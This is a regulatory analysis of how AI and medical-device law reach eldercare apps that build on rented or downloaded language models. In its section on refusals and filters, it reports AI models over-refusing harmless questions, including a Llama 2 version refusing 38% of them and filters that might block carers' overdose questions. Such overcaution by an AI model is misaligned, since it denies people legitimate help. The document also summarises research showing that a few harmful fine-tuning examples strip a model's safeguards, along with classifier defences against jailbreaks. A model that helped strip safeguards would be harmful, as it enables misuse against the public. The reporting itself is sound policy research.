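Suppose the companion's maker switches to a frontier model with 500 billion parameters, which its developer trained using 2 × 10^26 operations. Tuning it on the same billion tokens takes 3 × 10^21 operations, or 0.0015% of the combined total. The tuned model is over the threshold only because the total includes the original developer's computation.

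On a broad reading, fine-tuning makes the app maker a frontier developer, because it has trained a model whose total training compute, counted as the statute prescribes, exceeds 10^26 operations. Glassman gives this reading some support in *California's SB 53*, which describes the law as aimed at companies with revenue above $500 million that train, fine-tune or deploy a frontier model.

The narrow reading relies on the definition of a frontier developer, which requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The companion's maker has used about 1/33,000 of that amount. If a company could count the computing power used to train the original model, this clause would add very little, because every finished frontier model has passed the threshold by definition. A defender of the broad reading could reply that the clause covers unfinished training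 runs, but that explains only the words "intends to use", not "has used".

The counting rule also has an obvious purpose on the narrow reading. A large laboratory usually trains a model in stages, with a long first run followed by rounds of reinforcement learning. Without the rule, the laboratory could argue that no single stage exceeded 10^26 operations.

Other parts of the statute also favour the narrow reading, including the legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a yearly review of the definitions, meant to keep "frontier developer" limited to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". The department must also consider whether a company can tell before it starts training that the law will cover it. A fine-tuner often can't, because it doesn't know how much computation its supplier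 used. The narrow reading is clearly the better one, and the companion's maker is very probably not a frontier developer. The legislature could have settled the matter with one more sentence, and the department, which accepted comments on the definitions until June 2026, could still recommend adding it.

The broad reading matters most for large companies outside the AI industry. A small companion maker it covers would have to produce a transparency report and incident reports, but would not face the main civil penalties. The pharmacy chain with $100 billion in revenue would become a large frontier developer, with all the heavier duties, if it spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning the frontier model it rents.

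New York uses California's definition of a frontier model, so its law has the same ambiguity. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment to the RAISE Act removed a test based on $100 million of computing costs and a clause that covered models distilled from a frontier model. An app company that distils a frontier model into a small one is therefore safer than it would have been under the original text.

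California nearly adopted a clear answer in 2024 with SB 1047, the more demanding bill that preceded SB 53. Early versions held the original developer responsible for derivatives of its model, however much others had changed them. Companies that release their weights objected that they could not control what others did with them, while start-ups feared that a little fine-tuning would make them developers. Under the final bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model using more than 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million would have become responsible for the result. Below that threshold, responsibility would have stayed with the original developer. At about $3 per chip-hour, the companion's 30 hours on eight chips would cost roughly $700. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 has no equivalent threshold.

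Under the European Commission's April draft, a company that modified a model below 10^25 FLOP would also have become a systemic-risk provider if the original training and the modification together exceeded that figure, and it knew or should have known the original amount. The final guidelines omit this rule. Someone who adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, yet has used less than a third of the original computation. The result could be a model above the systemic-risk line that nobody has assessed for systemic risk, which the AI Office had wanted to prevent.

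### Does computation measure the change in risk?

The main objection to the one-third test is that a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that cheaply fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from a site like 4chan, producing a far riskier bot. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safeguards somewhat.

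The second finding matters more for eldercare. Makers of companion apps don't train them on hate speech, but training an app to be warm and agreeable might make it less likely to tell a resident with chest pain to call an ambulance. The one-third test would not detect this change.

The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy but uses it mostly for practical reasons. Computation is fairly easy to estimate, and it rises with both model size and the amount of data. A modification that uses a third of the original computation has probably changed the model's behaviour and involved a lot of new data, which are what the documentation and copyright duties cover. The original provider also can't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk. The Commission replaced the draft's fixed figures with a relative threshold because training a large model takes more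 computation than training a small one on the same data.

The European Commission also wanted to leave most companies alone. In its *General FAQ*, it writes that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden. In the April draft, the AI Office went further and assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. Given what Qi and colleagues had shown two years earlier, that assumption looks doubtful for anyone who deliberately strips a model's safeguards, though it is much more reasonable for companies like the companion's maker.

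Under the guidelines, the test is whether the change is significant, and the one-third figure is only indicative. The Commission could therefore in principle treat a modification that removes safeguards as significant even if it used little computation. The FAQ makes this harder to predict because it presents the one-third figure as the test itself. Hacker and Holweg would build the exception into the rule by combining a computation threshold with a structured review of whether the modification introduces or increases risks. That would cover the hate-speech bot, but it would also require every small app maker to carry out a risk review before it knew whether the rules applied to it, which is the burden the Commission was trying to avoid. California's SB 1047 expressly included the removal of safeguards against hazardous misuse in its definition of "post-training modification", according to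 a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Below the threshold, it isn't clear who has to document the fine-tuning. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even though the provider may know nothing about the changes and the Act doesn't require the modifier to disclose them. CMS advises app makers to record why their modifications fall below the threshold. For the companion, that record could be one page with the parameter count, the number of tokens and the multiplication.

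## What reaches the app through its model supplier

The frontier laws place no duties on the makers of the medication app and the companion, but each relies on a model developer that may have substantial duties under them. The effects on the app makers vary in legal force. In the EU they have a right to certain documents, and if an app is high-risk, the AI Act requires its maker and the model supplier to agree in writing on what information the supplier will provide. Usage policies are contract terms that the supplier mostly chooses itself. Refusals to answer legitimate medical questions are a side effect of safeguards, and the sudden loss of a model would be a side effect of someone else's dispute with the developer.

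### The documents a supplier must provide

Under Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must draw up information for companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, keep it current and make it available to them. The text in the European Commission's *Article 53* doesn't distinguish between high-risk apps and others, so the medication app's maker has a right to this information however the law classifies the app. Because the duty covers companies that only "intend" to use the model, the maker can ask for the information while it is still choosing a provider. The Commission expects providers to supply the documents without being asked, but those whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

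The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the licence and the acceptable use policies;
- the release date, the methods of distribution and the versions of relevant software;
- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the tools, infrastructure and instructions needed for integration, and how the model interacts with outside hardware and software;
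- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer curated them.

The maker could learn from this whether the model accepts photographs of pill boxes and how many drug labels fit into one request, but not how often the model gets a drug interaction wrong. The developer must record its evaluation results in a separate file, which it gives to the AI Office and national authorities when they ask.

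Annex XII is only a minimum, however. Article 53 also requires the documents to give app makers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. A supplier that knew its model often confused milligrams with micrograms and left this out would arguably be in breach, even if it had covered every item in the annex. Its best defence would be the clause protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and the Act has no rule for weighing that clause against the app maker's need to know.

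Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, is more optimistic. Teichmann compares the documents to a model card, a standard summary that includes benchmark results and known failure modes, and argues that app makers will therefore receive what they need to manage risk. But Annex XII leaves out both benchmark results and failure modes. Teichmann also says Article 53 requires documenting "foreseeable unintended outcomes". That phrase isn't in Article 53 or Annex XII. It comes from Annex IV, which lists what the maker of a high-risk system must document, so the duty falls on the app maker.

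The voluntary code of practice for GPAI models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, goes a little further. Its Model Documentation Form collects the documentation in one place and marks which entries are for app makers and which are for the authorities. Signatories also promise to answer an app maker's request for further information, normally within 14 days, if the app maker needs it to understand the model or comply with the Act. The medication app's maker could ask, for example, whether anyone has tested the model on drug names that look alike. This commitment is weaker than a statutory duty. A developer can point to the code to demonstrate compliance, but according to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

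The companion's maker may have no right to these documents. Developers of open-source models are exempt from providing them if the licence allows free access, use, modification and distribution, they don't charge for the model, and they publish the weights along with information on architecture and usage. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, but the companion's model, at about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the threshold for that tier. If the model's licence qualifies, the companion's maker has only what the developer has published, including the public summary of training content, which even open-source developers must provide.

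Model suppliers vary widely in how much they disclose publicly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers had changed many of the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index counts only what companies publish, whereas a supplier can meet Article 53(1)(b) by giving documents to its customers privately. The scores also date from before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine. Still, they suggest that an app maker should read a supplier's documents before committing to it.

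American app makers have no equivalent right, though like anyone else they can read the transparency reports that the state frontier laws require.

### What medical software needs from a component

If the medication app counts as a medical device, its maker will normally follow IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical software, and ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A rented language model fits well within IEC 62304's category of "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), which covers components that were not developed for medical use or whose development records are missing.

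| What the maker needs to know about the component | What Annex XII provides |
|---|---|
| Its name, manufacturer and exact version | Release date and versions of relevant software |
| The hardware and software it needs | Tools, infrastructure and instructions for integration |
| Whether it performs well enough for its role in the product | Intended tasks, but no performance figures |
| Its known faults, if the supplier publishes a list | Nothing |
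| How likely a failure is to cause harm, and how serious the harm would be | Nothing |
| Problems that emerge once the product is in use | Up-to-date documents, but no incident notices |

Some of these gaps would remain even if suppliers were completely open. A supplier can't list a model's wrong answers the way a database company lists bugs, each with a number and a fix. A wrong answer about ibuprofen doesn't come from a faulty line of code, and the same model may answer correctly when the user words the question differently. The supplier also couldn't estimate the chance of harm, because that depends on whether the app shows the answer to a patient or a pharmacist.

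So the maker has to test the model itself. It might write 500 questions whose answers are on drug labels and run them through the finished app. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, no errors in n independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 3/n:

3 / 500 = 0.6%

For an app that answers 10,000 questions a day, that could still mean 60 wrong answers daily. The maker would need about 30,000 test questions, all answered correctly, to bring the limit down to one a day.

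The app maker also has to write its own documentation. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) has a downstream company rely on the model developer's summary of the training data and document only the layers it controls, such as fine-tuning data and the documents the app retrieves. In the paper's example, an advisory chatbot passes its assessment. Three weeks later the company rebuilds the index of documents that the chatbot searches, and the share of answers containing invented facts rises from 4% to 9%. The developer's documents are as accurate as before, because the model's weights haven't changed. In the medication app, the retrieved documents are drug labels, and only the app maker can keep track of which version of a label was used for each answer.

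### Written agreements for high-risk apps

A maker whose app is high-risk has a stronger claim to information. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the current wording of paragraph 4, which requires the maker of a high-risk AI system and any third party that supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply fully with the Act. The Digital Omnibus tightened this rule in July 2026. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported a provisional deal to extend the duty to cooperate to GPAI providers and to make breaches punishable. The final text does both by expressly naming AI models and adding Article 25(4) to the list of duties whose breach can lead to a fine.

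Fines are again capped at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies. An app maker with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000. Both sides have a duty to have an agreement, so a supplier that won't sign may put the app maker in breach as well.

Article 25 does not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices. The Commission may also limit Articles 17 to 25 for a product whose own safety law protects people equally well, and it has until August 2027 to specify the cases. Such a limit would be hard to justify for Article 25(4), because medical-device law puts its duties on the device's manufacturer and gives that manufacturer no comparable power over a company that only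 provides access to a language model.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, sets out what such agreements might contain. The supplier could tell the medication app's maker which health risks it has identified in the model and how it tested for them, how performance varies between settings, and what tends to make it worse. It could also report serious incidents, including those in other companies' products. If the same model had told users of a rival app to double their dose of a heart drug, for example, the maker would want to know that day, but Annex XII would not oblige the supplier to tell it. The Act's rules on serious incidents don't require suppliers to help with an investigation either, so any such duty has to come from Article 25(4).

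An agreement could also fill a gap in the app's logs. The maker of a high-risk system must keep the system's automatic logs that it controls. The medication app can store each question it sends and each answer it receives, but records of what happened in between, such as whether a filter intervened, stay on the supplier's servers. Schnurr notes that makers who use a model over an API typically have no access to such records.

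On Schnurr's reading, the supplier only has to answer requests that are necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and the more a component affects the system's risks, the more its supplier can be expected to reveal. The medication app's answers come almost entirely from the model, so its maker could ask for a lot. For highly sensitive material, such as unpatched security weaknesses, Schnurr suggests the supplier could show it to a trusted third party, which would vouch for it to the maker.

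Many app makers rent models through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock and have no contract with the developer. Article 25(4), taken literally, might require them to sign agreements with companies they have never dealt with. Schnurr proposes passing information along the existing contracts, from the developer to the cloud company and then to the app maker. This is more practical, but Article 25(4) barely covers the developer's duties to the cloud company, and Schnurr concedes that the Commission would need to clarify them. The developer's separate duty to provide the Annex XII documents doesn't depend on a contract.

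Schnurr's most contentious recommendation is that suppliers should be able to avoid Article 25(4) by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms. Schnurr would not let the exclusion count if the supplier has a contract concerning the high-risk system and knew of and accepted that use, for example because it advertised its model to hospitals. Schnurr argues that without a way to opt out, duties meant for high-risk systems would spread to suppliers who never expected them, and some might stop serving high-risk customers, which would be a real loss in fields such as medical treatment.

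The text of Article 25 suggests otherwise. When a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, paragraph 2 requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless that provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. Paragraph 4 has no such exception. Legislators amended both paragraphs in the same law and kept the exception only in paragraph 2, which suggests that they didn't want it in paragraph 4. Schnurr wrote in June, before legislators had formally adopted the changes, for a think-tank project with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. Schnurr's proposal would suit large suppliers, though that doesn't make it wrong. Regulators are already wary of boilerplate exclusions in a related context. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* warns that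 an exclusion in the terms of service may not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category.

If a supplier still won't provide the information, most of the burden falls on the app maker. Its own duties under the Act stay the same, so it has to make up for the missing information with more testing, find another supplier or keep the app off the market. It can complain to the AI Office about a GPAI provider under Article 89, but it won't get the documents that way by launch day. Automated checks can save some money. Paul and Nandy's software reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit in two company deployments with about 75% less labour. For the supplier's model, however, the software only checks that the training-data summary exists and is machine-readable.

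Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components from the duty to sign an agreement with the maker of a high-risk system, but it does not exempt suppliers of open-source GPAI models. If the companion is high-risk, the developer of its open-source model may therefore have to sign an agreement with a company that downloaded the weights without telling anyone, even if the developer is exempt from providing Annex XII documents. Schnurr suggests that the duty should apply only where there is a direct contract about the high-risk system. That would probably release the developer, but the companion's maker would then have no model supplier obliged to help it.

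### Usage policies

Annex XII of the AI Act requires the supplier to tell app makers which usage policies apply, but the Act leaves the content of those policies largely to the supplier. Three large developers have chosen rather different rules for medical uses.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, including medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also prohibit automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review. Anthropic's usage policy, which took effect in September 2025, treats healthcare as a high-risk use. If an app gives medical guidance directly to consumers, a qualified professional must review the guidance first, and the app must disclose that it uses AI. These requirements do not cover general wellness advice, such as advice on sleep or exercise. Google's additional terms for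 the Gemini API, as they stood in 2025, were the strictest of the three, ruling out clinical practice, medical advice and any use that needs clearance from a medical-device regulator.

Suppose again that a user of the medication app asks about ibuprofen and a blood thinner. An answer that quotes the label's warning is general information. If the app also sends the user's medicine list for the model to take into account, the answer looks much more like tailored advice. Under Anthropic's policy, a pharmacist would have to approve each answer before the user saw it, so the app could no longer reply within seconds. Under Google's terms, the app couldn't give the advice at all, and if it needed a regulator's clearance, it couldn't use that API for anything. The maker could limit the model to finding and quoting the right label passage, or have pharmacists approve a set of standard answers in advance.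 Either would make the app less flexible but probably safer.

No frontier law requires this professional review. The companies chose it, presumably because of liability and laws against practising medicine without a licence. The disclosure rule does overlap with law in the EU, where Article 50 of the AI Act requires AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI. Terms on health data also mostly follow the law. OpenAI's business terms forbid customers to send it health information covered by HIPAA, the American health privacy law, unless they have signed an agreement that HIPAA requires when a hospital or insurer passes patient data to a supplier. Many consumer apps are outside HIPAA, so their makers may never need one.

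A model supplier's contract term can become a legal duty for the organisation that uses the app. Teichmann points out that app makers must pass on a supplier's restrictions and may add their own. If a supplier requires a pharmacist to check every answer, the medication app's instructions may repeat that requirement. If the app is also high-risk, a care home that uses it must follow those instructions under Article 26 of the AI Act.

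The companion's maker runs the model itself, so the restrictions on the model come from its licence. For example, the acceptable use policy for Meta's Llama models prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine. But the developer of a downloaded model can't see what the companion tells residents or switch the companion off, so its terms are much harder to enforce than an API supplier's.

### Refusals and filters

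Developers have responded to the severe-risk duties in frontier laws partly by training models to refuse some requests and by filtering inputs and outputs. The laws don't list questions that a model must refuse, and any effect of these safeguards on a medication app is unintended.

There is a fairly small overlap between medicine and weapons. Rivastigmine, a dementia drug that many patients take as a skin patch, blocks the same enzyme as nerve agents do. Carers sometimes put on a new patch without removing the old one, which can cause an overdose. If a daughter asks what happens when too much of this enzyme is blocked, and how quickly, a filter for chemical weapons might flag her question. Botulinum toxin, which doctors use to treat muscle spasms after a stroke, presents a similar problem.

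Frontier AI rules probably don't cause most refusals of overdose questions. A question about how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous may be a sign of suicide risk, so developers would have reason to handle it carefully even without these rules. Self-harm is not a catastrophic risk under the state laws, nor is it one of the four risks that every developer must assess under the EU code.

*Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) provides the best evidence on filters of this kind. It reports tests of a system that Anthropic built mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The system cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%, which could raise the prices app makers pay. At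 that refusal rate, an app with 10,000 questions a day would see about 38 extra refusals. The figure for the medication app could be a good deal higher, because people ask it about toxic doses far more often than they ask a general chatbot.

Training can cause more refusals than filters do. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. The result shows that a model can be far too cautious, but it is little guide to the models on sale today, because that model is several generations old and few of the questions were medical.

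The maker of the medication app therefore has to measure refusals itself, using real questions from pharmacists and poison centres. A refusal can harm a user who has just taken a double dose and gets no guidance. Under ISO 14971, this would count as a foreseeable hazard. When the model refuses, the app can show the overdose section of the label and the number of the nearest poison centre, neither of which requires a language model.

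### Losing the model

An app maker can also lose its model because of a dispute it has no part in. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a GPAI provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can request a withdrawal without such an evaluation, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate.

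An overnight ban is still unlikely. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and if the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. But Article 93 doesn't require anyone to warn app makers or give them time to switch. If the Commission had the medication app's model withdrawn, the app would stop answering questions as soon as the supplier closed the API. The companion could probably keep running on its downloaded copy, at least for a while, because it is unclear what a recall would mean for weights already on other companies' servers.

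A private lawsuit now poses a similar risk in the United States. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026). They are using California's laws against unfair business practices to try to block further development of the most advanced models. If they won, apps would not necessarily lose the models they already use. The medication app might be left with an ageing model, and the wording of the order would determine whether its supplier could still correct that model's faults.

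Suppliers' own decisions are more likely to cause trouble. Suppliers routinely retire old models, and a supplier that finds Article 25(4) too burdensome could stop serving high-risk apps in Europe, as Schnurr fears. The usual precaution is to keep a second model from a different developer ready. This is expensive for medical software, because the maker has to test the second model as thoroughly as the first.

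### Why the fall detector is unaffected

The fall detector's maker has no model supplier, so nobody has to give it Annex XII documents. It already has the training records and test results that the medication app's maker would have to request. No usage policy restricts what it may tell the wearer. Its classifier outputs only "fall" or "no fall" and takes no questions, so refusals don't arise. Neither an order under Article 93 nor a ruling in San Francisco could cut off the maker's access to the classifier.

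Article 25(4) could still apply if the detector were high-risk and contained someone else's software, such as a motion-sensing library from a chip company. The maker would then need a written agreement with the chip company because of what the detector does, regardless of whether frontier models existed.

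## When these apps count as medical devices

An app maker can have every document its model supplier owes it and still need a regulator's permission to sell the app. Under device law, that depends on what the maker sells the product to do. A wristband that calls for help after a fall is usually outside device law or in its lowest class. The medication app could be outside device law or in almost any class, depending on how far its answers go. The wording of a single alert can change the companion's status.

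### A medical purpose

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what counts as a device under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 201(h) defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose disease or other conditions, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) expressly covers software that the manufacturer intends for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease. For an injury or disability, it covers only diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation. The omission of prevention and prediction matters for products that predict falls, because a fall is not a disease.

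In both the EU and the US, whether an app is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, but regulators use slightly different evidence of that intention. The MDR refers to the label, the instructions, the sales material and the maker's own clinical evaluation. American regulators can also consider a product's design and the circumstances in which the company sells it. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide for software companies, explains that device status in the EU depends almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does, rather than on how it works.

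A very small change in a claim can determine whether a product counts as a medical device. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document, accepts a claim that software tracks a person's sleep, work and exercise, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". It does not accept a claim that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder. By the same logic, the companion's maker can promise relaxation and better sleep, but a promise to treat depression would make the companion a device.

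A new function can also give a product a medical purpose. The fall detector gains one if its maker adds a feature that looks for irregular heart rhythms, even if the advertising still makes no medical claims. A disclaimer such as "not medical advice" is little help when the product's features and marketing contradict it.

### What American law leaves out

In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five kinds of software function from the device definition:

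- administrative software for health care, such as billing and scheduling;
- software for a healthy lifestyle that is unrelated to disease;
- electronic patient records, under certain conditions;
- software that only transfers, stores, converts or displays medical data;
- some decision support for health professionals.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on the lifestyle and decision-support exclusions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did this without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of that size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. Neither guidance document binds the agency or a court.

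The FDA's wellness guidance goes further than the statute. It covers low-risk products that might be devices as well as products that are not, and the FDA says it won't examine whether they are. The main change in 2026 concerned wearables. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) explains that the policy now expressly covers non-invasive products that estimate values such as blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose, if the results are used only for wellness purposes. In July 2025 the FDA had sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness bands, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. Six months later, the guidance listed a wristband that measures sleep, pulse and blood pressure as an example of an acceptable wellness product, provided the maker has validated the blood pressure values.

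The limits on alerts matter most for the companion. A wellness product may tell the user that a professional evaluation could help when a reading is outside the usual range. It may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, use clinical thresholds, recommend treatment or send continuing alerts meant to manage a disease. If a resident's pulse has been higher than usual for a week, the message "Her pulse has been outside her usual range, and a check-up may be helpful" probably stays within the policy, but "Possible atrial fibrillation" does not because it names a disease. The FDA also accepts an app that alerts a family member to unhealthy eating, so involving the family doesn't make a product medical.

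Wellness status isn't a mark of quality. The guidance notes that a product's inclusion does not establish that it is safe or effective.

### Decision support for nurses and for daughters

Under the Cures Act, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets them, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the current version, which the agency reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. The software must:

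1. not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors;
2. work with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single lab result or a clinical guideline;
3. support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. let that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device, which encouraged makers to list several options even when only one made sense. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA still considers single-recommendation software a device, but it no longer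 intends to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that drafts a treatment plan, which may include medication, for a patient with cognitive impairment. A professional then reviews and finalises the plan.

Software that gives recommendations to patients or their families meets the device definition, because the third criterion for exclusion requires the user to be a health professional. The guidance defines a professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other government body to provide health care. The same drug-interaction checker may therefore not be a device when a nurse uses it, but is one when a resident's daughter does.

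Even the nurse's version could fail the fourth criterion if another company's language model writes the answers. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and validated the software and what data the software relied on. The medication app's maker knows little about the model's training data, so it would struggle to do this for answers based on what the model learned in training. It could do much better by having the app show the drug label passage each answer is based on, which a nurse can check in a few seconds.

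### Devices the FDA chooses not to regulate

Between "not a device" and "regulated device" there is a large American middle category called enforcement discretion. A product in it may meet the legal definition of a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the requirements because the risk is low. The FDA publishes a list of 19 examples, several of which could describe parts of an eldercare product:

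- software that keeps track of medications and gives reminders that the user has set up;
- software that tells a user whether the medical literature reports an interaction between a herb and a drug;
- software that gives patients or carers a report on drug interactions, based on their age, diagnosis and current medicines;
- apps that let a user start a nurse call or an emergency call;
- apps that let a patient or carer send an alert to first responders.

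The list is broad enough to cover both the medication app's reminders and its warning about ibuprofen and blood thinners, even though the warning takes the user's own medicines into account.

The reminders on the FDA's list are ones the user has configured, and that wording matters. Suppose the app lets people photograph a prescription, and the language model reads it and sets the schedule. If the model misreads "once weekly" as "once daily" for methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, the result could be fatal. Users would see this function as a reminder, but it isn't clearly the kind the FDA decided to leave alone.

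Enforcement discretion is also less secure than a statutory exclusion. The FDA says its policy applies "at this time" and can change it without Congress. An app that meets the definition of a device is still legally a device, so its maker should record which item on the list it relies on and avoid adding functions that go beyond that item.

### Risk classes and Rule 11

A regulated device's class determines how much its maker must do. The United States has three classes. Most class I devices need no review before sale. Class II devices usually need 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need full premarket approval. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can enter class I or II through the De Novo procedure.

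The EU sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of ordinary class I software declares compliance itself. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must check the maker's quality system and documents before the maker can declare compliance. For a small app company, this check is the most important step because it can take many months and a good part of the budget.

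Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR classifies most medical software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration of someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

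The classification rule leaves few apps in class I. In 2024 a Hamburg appeal court put a dermatology app in at least class IIa, although the app mainly passed patients' photographs and answers to a doctor. In December 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the rule, but for now it applies as written.

The main guidance is *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), known as MDCG 2019-11. It comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of member state representatives, and isn't legally binding. Under this guidance, software is a device only if it does more with data than store, transmit or simply search it, and does so for the benefit of individual patients. An annex softens Rule 11 by basing the class on both how much the information contributes to a decision and how bad the outcome could be. Software that merely informs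 a decision can stay in class IIa even in a critical situation.

The group revised the guidance in June 2025. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found useful clarifications but no substantive changes. NSF's *MDCG 2019-11 Rev. 1* (2025) lists clarifications that include a stronger emphasis on stating the intended purpose precisely and new guidance on how Rule 11 applies to software for preventing disease, a purpose the rule doesn't mention.

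Great Britain regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from the EU directives that the MDR replaced. Their definition of a medical device also depends on a medical purpose, but it lacks the MDR's references to prediction and prognosis. They have no equivalent of the MDR's Rule 11, so much stand-alone software is in class I, and its maker can register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency without an outside check. The government has long planned to move riskier software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, and Northern Ireland applies the MDR, so a company that meets the EU's requirements can usually sell throughout the United Kingdom. British class I registration doesn't allow a company to sell in the EU.

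### Falls, beds and watches

The FDA's classification for bed-exit alarms predates all of this software. A "bed-patient monitor" (21 CFR 880.2400) is a battery-powered device under the mattress that signals when a patient tries to leave the bed. It is in class I and needs no premarket review. A camera or radar that detects bed exits with machine learning has the same purpose but doesn't exactly match this description.

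The status of a wearable fall detector is less settled. Its maker can argue that a fall is an event rather than a disease or condition, and that calling for help is not treatment. The decision-support guidance offers some support, because it says activity monitors are not devices unless their makers intend or market them for a medical purpose. The enforcement-discretion list helps only partly, because the emergency apps on it let a person start the call, whereas the test wristband calls by itself when the wearer is unconscious.

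Consumer watches show which features companies treat as medical devices. In 2018 Apple obtained FDA authorisation for the Apple Watch's electrocardiogram and irregular-rhythm notification, but introduced fall detection on the same watch without it. Google has sold fall detection on the Pixel Watch as an ordinary safety feature since 2023, but in 2025 it obtained clearance for a feature that detects the loss of a pulse. Both Google features call emergency services, but a missing pulse is a medical condition, and detecting it requires a physiological signal.

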